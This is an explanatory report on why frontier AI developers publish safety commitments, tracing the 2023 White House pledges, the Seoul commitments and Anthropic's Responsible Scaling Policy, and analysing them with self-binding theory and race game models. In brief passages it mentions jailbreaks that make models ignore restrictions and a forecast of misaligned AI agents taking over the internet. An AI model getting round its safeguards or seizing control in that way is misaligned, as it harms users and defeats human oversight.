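# Why AI developers make public safety commitments: tying their own hands, coordinating with rivals and inviting outside pressure

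## What a public safety commitment is, and the race in which it is made

A public safety commitment is a published statement in which a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) says what it will or will not do to keep its systems safe. The most important commitments come from frontier developers, the companies building AI models that are among the most capable of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 these companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to guard them against theft and misuse. Some have also promised to delay or withhold a model until adequate safeguards exist. These promises are puzzling because most are voluntary and the companies making them compete fiercely with one another.

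### The race

The leading developers are very close in capability. In November 2026, *AI #195*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), put OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index and three points behind it on another. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, by CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous critic of Anthropic, expected the company to have a lead of less than a month when it would most want time for safety research.

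Suppose a developer three weeks ahead of its nearest rival believes its next model needs three more months of testing. If it waits alone, the rival ends up more than two months ahead. The developer loses customers and investors, and the public gets a comparable model anyway, perhaps one developed less carefully. If all the developers wait, their order stays the same and every model gets tested. Each company, deciding alone, therefore has reason to move faster than it would without rivals. The faster the technology advances, the further a delay of any given length sets a company back.

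The money at stake adds to the pressure. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic is now a public company worth $1 trillion. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) called the contest for market share and investors' cash "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, likewise describes a commercially driven "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks more acute. It also raises the concern that a company that declined to build the technology might leave it to authoritarian powers.

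### Three kinds of commitment

The first public safety commitments to gain wide notice were joint pledges brokered by a government. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight commitments. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets them out. The companies would have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find faults ("red-teaming"), with particular attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks. They would share information about dangers with one another and with governments. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy and run. They would also publish reports on what each significant new model could and could not do. The other four commitments covered rewards for people who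 report flaws, markers on AI-generated sound and images, research on societal risks, and the use of AI against problems such as cancer and climate change. Commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies intended all eight commitments to last until regulation on the same matters came into force.

Nearly all of this is a promise to do something rather than to refrain from doing something. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not explained how red-team results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could find a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway while still following the letter of the eight commitments.

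The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 partly closed that gap. On the opening day of an international AI summit, the UK government announced that it and South Korea had persuaded 16 companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, to sign. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would name the thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how the company would stay below them, and describe what it would do if it could not. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The joint text was largely a commitment to make further commitments, and it left each company to set its own thresholds, with advice from governments and others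 where appropriate.

Those further promises are the frontier safety frameworks, company policies that link dangerous capabilities in a model to the safeguards they require. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023, well before Seoul. "Scaling" means making models more capable, chiefly by training them with more computing power. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in the idea, singled out the policy's commitment to pause scaling, or delay the deployment of new models, whenever the company's ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. Anthropic made this commitment unilaterally, so it applied regardless of what rivals did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months.

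### How an if-then commitment works

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes the commitment at the core of these frameworks. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment if it needs to. The paper explains that this lets a company prepare for dangers that have not yet arrived without slowing its work unnecessarily. People who think catastrophe is near and people who think the fear is overblown can both agree to such a commitment, since each group expects the tests to prove it right.

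METR, a research organisation that evaluates models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, worked through an example involving biological weapons in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). In the example, the capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers the commitment, is reached when a model can guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory procedures that would otherwise require an expert.

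The developer then has to test for that ability early, because a company that discovers the danger only after the model is in use has lost its chance to prepare. Anthropic's first policy therefore provided for tests every three months and a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin intended to give warning before a model reached the threshold. By October 2024, according to its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic was relying on observation and rough estimates because its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence (Anthropic, 2026).

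If the test comes out positive, METR's example calls for two safeguards. The first is a combination of restrictions, monitoring and trained refusals reliable enough that no user, inside or outside the company, can get the model's help with a weapon. The second is information security strong enough that nobody can steal the weights and run the model without those restrictions.

The delay required depends on which safeguard the company lacks. Without reliable restrictions, it may not deploy the model, even to its own staff. Without adequate security, it must protect the existing weights as best it can and build no more models with the same ability until security improves. Once both safeguards work, the company may resume development and deployment, and the public benefits from the same biological knowledge in medicine.

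Something close to this sequence took place in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the safeguards it calls ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level 3"). They included classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, to block content that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. But the "if" turned out to be much harder to judge than the formula suggests. In the post announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results didn't establish that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that a stronger model was available before they ended. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. A less cautious company, with the same results and the same wording, could have argued that no model had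 crossed the line.

METR also foresaw that careful developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, and it suggested an escape clause for that case. A company could continue scaling if it had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, including pushing hard for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe.

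### Promises and their neighbours

A safety document can contain forecasts and recommendations as well as promises. Amodei's essay of September 2026 has all three within a few paragraphs. He worries that in six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, which is a forecast. He urges companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which is a recommendation. He also commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to the company, a step that the White House accord of the same month also favoured for the industry. This is a promise, and whether Anthropic keeps it can be judged by whether the evaluators get that access.

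Plans are easier to mistake for promises, because both concern the company's own conduct. Since February 2026, Anthropic has published a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and has promised to grade publicly. Anthropic would break its word by refusing to publish the grades, but not by missing a goal. The policy revision that introduced the roadmap also separated what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

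A promise has to limit what a company is free to do, so it can be tested by asking what would breach it. In April 2026 Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even where the policy does not require it. Nothing the company does could breach that clarification, because it restates a freedom the company already had.

### How firmly a commitment binds

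Promises also differ in how hard they are to undo. The weakest is a statement of intent, which a company can abandon with no consequence beyond embarrassment. The White House pledges are not much stronger. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the announcement had no enforcement or compliance mechanism, though the firm thought breaking a public promise might leave a company exposed.

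A policy that the company may rewrite has more force. It gives staff instructions while it is in effect, and Anthropic has a procedure for employees to report violations. Its force is limited because the company controls the text. Between September 2023 and May 2026, Anthropic issued eight versions of its RSP, one of them a comprehensive rewrite. It logs each change publicly, so outsiders can see what has been removed, but they cannot prevent the removal.

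A company would find it harder to retreat from a policy if changes needed the approval of a body it did not fully control. Anthropic has moved partly in this direction. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, has been able to request external review of Anthropic's risk reports, and the company needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. These powers are much weaker than a veto over changes to the company's promises.

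A contract is more binding because it gives someone else enforceable rights. If a developer signed a contract guaranteeing an evaluator two years of access, it could not end that access after six months without getting the evaluator's consent or risking a lawsuit. Law is the most binding, because a company cannot repeal it.

California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks, but the laws leave companies considerable choice over the contents. Anthropic addresses such requirements in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its RSP. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that this framework was weaker than the RSP and placed no binding limits on models used only inside the company. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the exchange. Promises about when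 to hold a model back, which have the most bearing on the race, therefore remain mostly in policies that the companies can rewrite.

### Why promise in public

Publishing a safety policy leaves a company less free than keeping it private, but there are three reasons to do it. A public commitment can hold the company to its better judgement when it is tempted to act against it. It can show rivals that the company would match their restraint. It can also give outsiders a specific standard to campaign for the company to meet.

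The three reasons in this report's title come mostly from METR and Anthropic. In 2023 METR argued that adopting a responsible scaling policy (RSP) would make a developer turn general caution into specific, enforceable measures, and that third parties would then compare and criticise different companies' policies. Anthropic said in 2026 that it had hoped its policy would be an "internal forcing function" that made safeguards a requirement for launching a model, and would start a "race to the top" in which other companies introduced similar policies. It had also hoped to press governments and rivals to act when a threshold was crossed. The idea that outsiders might press the developer itself is closer to METR's argument, since METR wanted outsiders to be able to notice when a developer failed to do what it had said.

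Some of these purposes need firmer promises than others. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, argues that a safety practice can influence regulation without an ironclad commitment, because legislators can take existing industry practice as a minimum. A promise meant to restrain a company's future leaders needs to be firmer, because it may not restrain them if they can delete it.

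Companies also have self-interested motives. Guarding model weights protects both the public and what the White House text called the companies' "core intellectual property". A reputation for care attracts staff. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits had joined because of some responsible practice. Voluntary pledges may also influence whether legislation follows, and Ee and O'Brien left open whether the 2023 pledges would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it. Karpf noted that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares.

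Amodei answers suspicion of this kind by listing choices that lost Anthropic money or favour, including its support for California's law when AI regulation was unpopular, its strict biological filters, and its delay of a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz accepted that the losses were substantial, but thought that in several cases other considerations had forced the choice. The text of a promise will rarely settle such a dispute, because a sincere company and a calculating one could publish the same words.

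## The first reason: resisting one's own future temptation

A company that sincerely intends to hold back a dangerous model still has something to gain from promising to do so, because it will have to decide later and under more pressure. Suppose a developer resolves today not to release any model that could help someone build a biological weapon until its safeguards work. The resolution requires no sacrifice yet, and nobody objects. Eighteen months later, such a model is finished, a rival has announced a launch for the following week, investors expect revenue, and the safeguards need another three months. The same executives, with the same values, may now find good reasons to release it. If they can foresee this today, they have reason to make it harder for themselves to release the model later.

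### Why a good plan comes undone

Economists call this problem time inconsistency: a choice that looks best in advance no longer looks best when the moment comes. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, describes knowing that he will want to watch the late film at his hotel and wishing that he wouldn't. He asks for a room without a television, and would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) lists several ways people restrict their own future choices: they remove an option, make it more expensive, delay it, or keep themselves from learning that it exists.

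The best-known case of self-binding is that of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without going to his death. The social theorist Jon Elster built an account of self-binding on this story in his book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He held that self-binding must set some process going in the outside world, as Ulysses did by having himself tied up, so a firm resolution alone does not count. A company's private decision to be careful is only a resolution. Publishing it comes closer to self-binding, because staff, journalists and customers may then react to a breach in ways the company cannot stop.

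*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even without weakness of will, a clear-headed planner with fixed aims can run into the same trouble. In one of its examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. If people believed that the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the government's best course. So they build the houses, and the government builds the dams. The government has done what was best in the circumstances, but the outcome is worse than if it had been bound from the start not to build them.

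The government makes a mistake when it finally decides, because it takes the houses as given and ignores that people built them because they expected the dams. Deciding afresh at each stage gives the best overall result only if expectations didn't influence what people did earlier, or if what they did didn't affect the outcome. Kydland and Prescott stressed that policymakers can make this mistake without being short-sighted, "stupid or evil".

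The same thing can happen inside an AI company. Suppose its engineers expect management to launch the next model whether or not the safeguards are ready. They have little reason to put safeguards ahead of other work, so the safeguards run late. When the model is finished and a rival is about to launch, management releases the model without them. If the engineers had believed that management would hold back an unprotected model, they might have finished the safeguards on time, and the company would have given up little by keeping its promise. The strongest case for self-binding is that people prepare for a rule when they believe it, so a company with a firm commitment may have to choose between a late launch and an unprotected one less often than a company with none.

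### Restraining oneself and convincing others

Schelling had first studied self-binding in bargaining, where its purpose is to influence somebody else. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes a hypothetical buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and he shows the bet to the seller. Paying more would now leave him worse off than walking away, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. A buyer without such a bet could stake his reputation instead, but only if other people would learn what he had promised and whether he kept his word.

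In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon later distinguished two ways a government can show that it means what it says, which he calls tying hands and sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by creating audience costs, which the public at home will impose if they fail to follow through. They sink costs by paying in advance, for instance to mobilise troops, and can't recover the money whatever they do next. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands carries a greater risk of war.

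Fearon's leaders want to convince other states, while Elster's Ulysses wants to restrain himself, and his ropes would work just as well if the Sirens did not know about them. A developer may want to do both, but spending money in advance and risking an audience cost do not serve both aims equally. Heavy spending on safety research might persuade rivals that the company is serious. But money already spent does not make an early launch less tempting, unless it has bought safeguards that remove the need to wait. An audience cost does make the launch less attractive, because the company incurs it only if it breaks its word.

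In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on Cold War crises, Reiter (2025) argues that states avoid tying their hands in practice because they dread being dragged into the wrong war, and that they instead make flexible commitments that leave them a way out.

Anthropic widened the escape clause in its RSP between the first and second versions, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed it whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In a close race, this is much more likely than an extreme emergency.

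### How much temptation a promise can withstand

If a company breaks a safety promise, the audience cost might be resignations, lost customers or hostile attention from legislators. Invented numbers can illustrate when that cost is high enough to matter.

Suppose a company gains 100 by breaking its promise but loses 150 if the breach is exposed. If the chance of exposure is 0.5, the expected loss is 0.5 × 150 = 75. That is less than the gain, so a company that considers only these figures breaks its promise. If the chance is 0.8, the expected loss is 120 and the company keeps its promise. The expected loss equals the gain when the chance is two-thirds. A company can therefore strengthen its promise by making a breach easier to detect, without raising the penalty.

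Breaking the promise in secret is not the only way out, however. The company can also rewrite its policy. Suppose a rewrite costs 60. The company is sure to pay this, because it makes the change in public, but the cost is smaller because an open change of mind looks better than cheating. With the chance of exposure at 0.8, a secret breach still costs 120 on average, but the company no longer needs one. It rewrites the policy, launches the model and comes out 40 ahead. The promise now binds only against gains below the cheaper of the two exits:

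gain < the smaller of (chance of exposure × cost of exposure) and (cost of revision)

Better detection no longer helps. Making exposure certain, rather than 80% likely, raises the expected loss from a secret breach from 120 to 150, but that doesn't matter to a company that can openly abandon its policy and lose only 60. Inspectors and whistleblowers can make a company follow its policy, but they do much less to stop it from changing the policy.

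If the race intensifies and the gain from launching rises to 300, a penalty of 150 would not deter the company even when exposure is certain. With a 0.8 chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed 375, and revising the commitment would have to be as unattractive to the company as breaking it. A fixed penalty is therefore most reliable when the company has little to gain from launching. The most capable models are likely to bring the largest gains, and they are also the ones that most need the safeguards.

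The penalty may grow, since the public would probably punish a broken promise more severely if the model frightened people. Nobody knows whether it would grow as fast as the commercial gain. The calculation also leaves out conscience. Executives who dislike breaking their word would feel bad about it even if nobody found out, and for some of them that may be a stronger deterrent than any other consequence.

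### The effect inside the company

A promise can also influence a company long before anyone is tempted to break it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, gives the fullest description of this "forcing function" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that the effect "doesn't rely on commitments being ironclad". It needs only a public standard that the company would be embarrassed to miss.

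His main example is resistance to jailbreaks, the tricks users play to make a model ignore its restrictions. Researchers can build a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, but the company must also do at least six other kinds of work. Engineers must build the classifier into the systems that serve customers, keep those systems fast and cheap, and update them as the classifier changes. Other staff must deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, rule on requests for exemptions, and get the same protection running at partner companies that offer the model. These people report to different managers, have other urgent work, and disagree about what is dangerous.

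Good intentions can easily fail in such an arrangement. Suppose that each of the six tasks independently has an 80 per cent chance of being done properly, and that the protection fails if any task does. The chance that all six succeed is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. If a written requirement raises each chance to 95 per cent, the overall chance rises to about 74 per cent. To do this, the requirement has to settle for every department whether the work matters, so that nobody argues about it again. It doesn't have to overcome a powerful temptation in any one department.

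According to Karnofsky, the goal had force mostly because everyone knew it was public and had the leadership's support. Anyone who endangered it could expect objections, and perhaps a complaint to someone senior. An executive responsible for the policy met regularly with the departments involved. Missing a goal could embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and show up in performance reviews. When staff considered weakening a safeguard, somebody often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next public report.

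This channel works best when the target is difficult but within reach. Karnofsky compares it to running five kilometres, where he gets a better time by trying to beat his own record than by trying to beat the world record. When Anthropic turned to its next and much harder level of safeguards, he found that the urgency had gone, because the goals were "daunting and abstract". The channel also needs employees who take the policy seriously, and Karnofsky says that policies of this kind rely on such people for most of their effect. Embarrassment is also a mild penalty, which may be enough to get an engineer to finish a classifier this month instead of next but is less likely to make a chief executive give up a major launch.

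His evidence should carry some weight because he watched the process from inside and freely criticises parts of it. But he is an employee describing one company, and he was arguing that the policy could drop its firmest promise, to pause, and keep most of its force. He admits it is an open question whether the replacement goals will work as well.

### Making the exit slower or more expensive

If a promise is only as strong as the easiest way out of it, a company that wants to bind itself should make its policy harder to change, which it can do in several ways.

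One way to resist this temptation is to require the consent of someone other than the managers who want to launch. Schelling's essay describes a buyer whose board has authorised him to pay $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, so he can't offer more however hard the seller pushes. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contains a narrower requirement. According to Williams and Freund, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve its risk report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger the model adds to what already exists. Williams and Freund suggested requiring the board's approval before any release above a certain level of capability. Even that would help only if the directors were under less pressure than the managers. Directors who answer to the same investors and see the same rival pulling ahead may agree to make an exception.

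Delay instead reduces the gain from changing the policy. Suppose a change takes effect only after six months' notice, and launching six months late is worth 40 instead of 100. A developer that would lose 60 by revising the policy would then lose more than it gained. Kydland and Prescott proposed something similar for economic policy, with Congress passing rules that took effect two years later. They also wanted the rules to be simple, so that everyone could see when a policymaker departed from them.

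But notice periods need exceptions for emergencies, which Kydland and Prescott allowed for, and a company losing a race can easily persuade itself that it faces an emergency. A patient company can also give notice early. Schelling observed in his 1982 lecture that compulsory delays mainly stop an impulsive self that cannot stay in control until the delay ends, whereas competition among AI developers has already lasted for years. Karnofsky began pressing for Anthropic's rewrite in February 2025, a year before the company published it, and he wanted it done well before the company reached the thresholds that would have required a pause. Six months' notice would not have stopped him, and probably should not have, since a delay is meant to let considered changes through.

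A company can also promise to publish its reasons for every change. Anyone proposing a change must then write an argument that critics will read, which may be enough to stop a change that nobody wants to defend. This works less well against intelligent people who have talked themselves into something. The penalty for revising a policy also depends on how the audience reacts. Karnofsky wants readers to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. That is reasonable if the old rule was a mistake, and a rule can bind a company to the wrong thing. But if everyone did this, the penalty in the worked example might fall from 60 to 20, and the promise would restrain the company only when the temptation to break it was weak.

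Channels for staff to report violations make secret breaches riskier. Williams and Freund list an anonymous channel at Anthropic, a yearly outside review of whether the company has followed its main procedures, and a rule that ordinary staff may read the risk reports without redactions. These measures let informed employees watch what the company does. But an employee can report a violation only while the rule exists, and a company can pass a review of its procedures and still make a terrible decision. Williams and Freund also describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework" under version 3.0, because it sets its own safety goals and judges its own progress towards them.

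### Whether a company can bind itself at all

All these devices leave the company a third way out, which is to keep the text but reinterpret it. In his essay, Schelling calls this casuistry, where someone who wants to retreat from a commitment looks for a reading under which he isn't retreating. Safety policies make this easy because the company itself usually decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky writes that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the capabilities in question, since the old policy would otherwise have required a pause or slowdown. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. But if a convenient reading means a loss of 20, the company loses less that way than by either of the other two, and harsher penalties for breaking the rule only make such a reading more valuable.

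A company that writes, interprets and amends its own rule is like someone making a promise to himself. Schelling noted in his lecture that the law does not recognise such promises. "The promise requires an addressee", he said, and whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it, so someone who promises himself something can release himself whenever he likes. Publishing a commitment gives it an audience, but the audience is not much like a party to a contract. A lender who isn't repaid will take the borrower to court, while it is less clear who will pursue a company for releasing a useful product three months too soon, when its customers wanted the product and its investors wanted the revenue.

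The company could create an addressee by giving somebody a financial claim on it. Suppose it signs a contract to forfeit 400 to an outside body if it launches without the required safeguards, which exceeds even the gain of 300. Schelling pointed out in 1956 that the third party in such an arrangement may be willing to negotiate. If the company waits, the outside body receives nothing, so it might accept 100 to waive its claim. The company would then launch and keep 200. Schelling suggested making the agreement with so many people that buying them all out would be impractical, or with an institution whose success depended on never renegotiating. An outside body that cared more about safety than money would also work.

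Legal scholars have met the same difficulty with constitutions. *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, asks what could serve as Ulysses's ropes for a political community, and why powerful people would obey rules that conflict with their immediate interests. Elster came to doubt the comparison between constitutions and Ulysses. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, which opens his later book on the subject, Elster (2000) recalls his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, objecting that political actors want to tie other people's hands and never their own. Elster thought this too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view.

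The idea of self-binding fits companies fairly well. The founders who write a safety policy may be trying to bind their successors, and a safety team may be trying to bind the people who sell the product. Self-binding is less mysterious when the people who make a promise and the people who want to break it are different people in the same firm, as they often are. But this also means that the promise lasts only as long as its supporters have enough influence to defend it.

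When a company loosens its policy, employees and outsiders have to decide whether it has learned something or given in. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates in Homer's poem know which Ulysses to trust. They can trust the earlier one, because he gave his orders before he heard the Sirens. A company, however, faces temptation all the time. Its new policy may be a realistic correction to a naive one or a retreat from a sincere one, and the company could publish the same reasons in both cases.

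A company can also use up its audience's trust. A critic replying to Karnofsky's post said that Anthropic employees had claimed more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, although its text had always allowed revision. Because listeners believed them, the policy was harder to abandon than its wording alone would have made it. Williams and Freund reported that some people lost trust in Anthropic's promises after it dropped its commitment to pause. Schelling had warned that giving way can make an earlier commitment look like a fraud and invite doubt about the next one. A company that has abandoned one promise may therefore find the next one easier to abandon, because fewer people believed it.

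## The second reason: showing rivals that restraint would be matched

Even a company that trusts itself to hold back a dangerous model may launch it because it expects its rivals to launch theirs. If every developer reasons this way, they may all race even though each would rather they all slowed down. A convincing public promise of restraint can change what rivals expect and make it less risky for them to hold back too.

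### Two games that look alike

Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down for safety work or to race. The table shows what a developer gains from each combination, in invented units.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 3 | 2 |

Two rival AI companies do best if they both slow down, because they keep their places in the market and run less risk of a disaster. A company that races alone wins customers but also bears more of that risk, so it ends up worse off than if both had slowed. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers to slow down if the other does and to race if the other races.

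The best choice depends on p, the chance that the rival slows. The expected payoff is 4p for slowing and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, for racing, so slowing is better when p is above 2/3. A company that is 60% confident its rival will slow will race, because the expected payoff is 2.6 for racing and 2.4 for slowing. If a public promise raises its confidence to 75%, the payoffs become 2.75 for racing and 3 for slowing, so it slows. The strongest case for promising in public is that a race like this can continue purely because the companies are too pessimistic about each other. Each races because it expects the other to, which confirms the other's pessimism.

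Now suppose racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the first company to launch would capture most of the market. The expected payoff from racing is then 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from slowing, however likely the rival is to slow. Even a company certain that its rival will slow gets 5 by racing and only 4 by slowing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies race and get 2 each, though each would get 4 if both slowed. A signal of good intentions won't change this unless something also changes the payoffs, because a company that believes the signal still does better by racing.

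People often describe the AI race in words that fit both games. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to control the pace of development. The signatories said that competitive pressure stopped any lab from slowing alone. A company that slows alone gets 0 in both games, so to tell them apart we need to know what it would do if it were sure that its rivals would slow.

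Whether rivals would match restraint may depend on the kind of restraint. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of AI models' choices in strategic situations, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, another name for the assurance game. If that is right, the same companies might agree on testing their models but not on how fast to build them.

Agreement also gets harder as the number of companies grows. Suppose a company has four rivals, and slowing has a payoff of 4 only if all of them slow. If each is independently 80% likely to slow, the chance that all four do is 0.8 to the fourth power, or 41%. For that chance to reach two-thirds, each must be about 90% likely to slow. Doubt about one company can keep the rest racing, so a believable promise from the least trusted developer helps more than another promise from the most trusted one.

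### Changing the odds

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, identified five things that make a company more willing to cooperate (*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, 2019). One is trust that the others will cooperate. The other four are changes to the payoffs in the table: a larger benefit from joint restraint, a smaller loss from restraint that nobody returns, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a worse expected outcome if everyone races.

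In the assurance game above, a one-point change in any of these payoffs in slowing's favor lowers the confidence a company needs from two-thirds to one-half. For example, if loyal customers would stay with a company that slowed alone, its payoff might rise from 0 to 1. The expected payoff from slowing would then be 1 + 3p, which is higher than the 2 + p from not slowing once p is above one-half. A promise therefore doesn't have to persuade rivals on its own, because customers, courts and regulators can reduce the amount of trust required.

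Repetition can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two companies face the same choice repeatedly, and each will race for good once the other has cheated. If both keep slowing, each gets 4 every round. A company that cheats gets 5 in that round and 2 in every later one. Slowing is the better choice if the chance of another round is always above one-third. Both companies racing for ever is also a stable outcome, so they are back in something like an assurance game, where each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

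Askell and her colleagues warned that very rapid progress could remove this advantage by making the race more like a game played once. A company that thinks its next model will put it permanently ahead of its rivals has little reason to fear later retaliation.

### What makes a promise believable

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking it. Cheap talk can still be useful when the parties' interests largely agree. In the assurance game, a company that promises to slow, and is believed, has good reason to keep its word, because once its rival slows, the company gets 4 by slowing and only 3 by racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, being believed gives the company a reason to break its promise and race.

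Even in the assurance game, a company's promise to slow down is weak evidence that it will. A company that has decided to race would still like its rival to slow down, because that raises its own payoff from 2 to 3, so it would make the same promise as a sincere company. Talk works best between companies that already know they would both rather slow down and only need to agree to do it.

Companies seldom know one another's payoffs so well. Suppose a rival that would get 3 from racing alone is sincere about slowing down, one that would get 5 is an opportunist, and a developer can't tell which it faces. Asking the rival to prove its sincerity by spending money wouldn't settle the question, because an opportunist would pay any price that a sincere rival would. The sincere rival gains 2 from being believed, since it moves from a shared race to shared restraint. The opportunist gains 3, because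 it can race while the other company waits.

A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If a company that promises to slow loses more than 1 when it races, an opportunist gets less from exploiting its rival than the 4 it would get by slowing. Fearon calls this tying hands, and a sincere company loses nothing by it as long as both companies keep their word.

Some upfront sacrifices can also help rivals tell a sincere company from an opportunist, if the opportunist would have to give up more. A company that is doing what it said loses little by letting outsiders inspect its work, while one that is hiding a faster programme loses a great deal. This is one reason to promise things that others can check. Rivals can see whether a company has published a test report or delayed a launch, but they have much more trouble seeing whether it has slowed the training of a model that only its own staff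 use.

A record of kept promises also helps. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which concerns how the United States could reassure other countries about powerful AI, gives two reasons: others may be more inclined to believe someone who has shown restraint before, and someone who values a good reputation has more to lose by breaking a promise. Askell and her colleagues add that trust and suspicion both tend to be returned. When one company visibly trusts another more, the other has reason to do the same. A little forgiveness can stop one misunderstanding from leading to growing suspicion on both sides.

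But a good record may not help rivals much in predicting the decisions that matter most. Patell and Guest describe a "power shift" problem, in which a penalty that deters a country today may look trivial once AI has made that country far more powerful. An aggressive country could behave well until then and break its word afterward. They also describe a "type shift" problem, in which the people in charge change, or the same people come to want different things. Both problems apply to companies. A developer that has kept ten easy promises has given its rivals only weak evidence that its next chief executive will keep a difficult one.

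### Unilateral and conditional commitments

A unilateral commitment holds whatever rivals do. In the assurance game, it is the most powerful signal a company can send. A rival that is certain the company will slow gets 4 for slowing and 3 for racing, so it slows too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival gets 4 for slowing and 5 for racing, so it races and leaves the committed company with nothing. A developer that makes a unilateral commitment is therefore betting that it is in an assurance game.

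A company making a conditional commitment offers to slow if its rival binds itself to slow too, and otherwise races. The rival can no longer get 5 by racing while the company slows, so it must choose between matching the offer, which gives it 4, and refusing, which gives it 2. This can work even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that each side can detect the other's breach and would be penalized for its own. Without a penalty, a company that has secured its rival's restraint can still raise its payoff from 4 to 5 by cheating.

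Conditional commitments also have weaknesses. Two companies may each wait for the other to go first, or disagree about whether their limits are similar. If a promise requires every developer to join, one refusal releases all the others. A company could reduce that risk by promising to slow once a stated number of its closest rivals have agreed to do the same.

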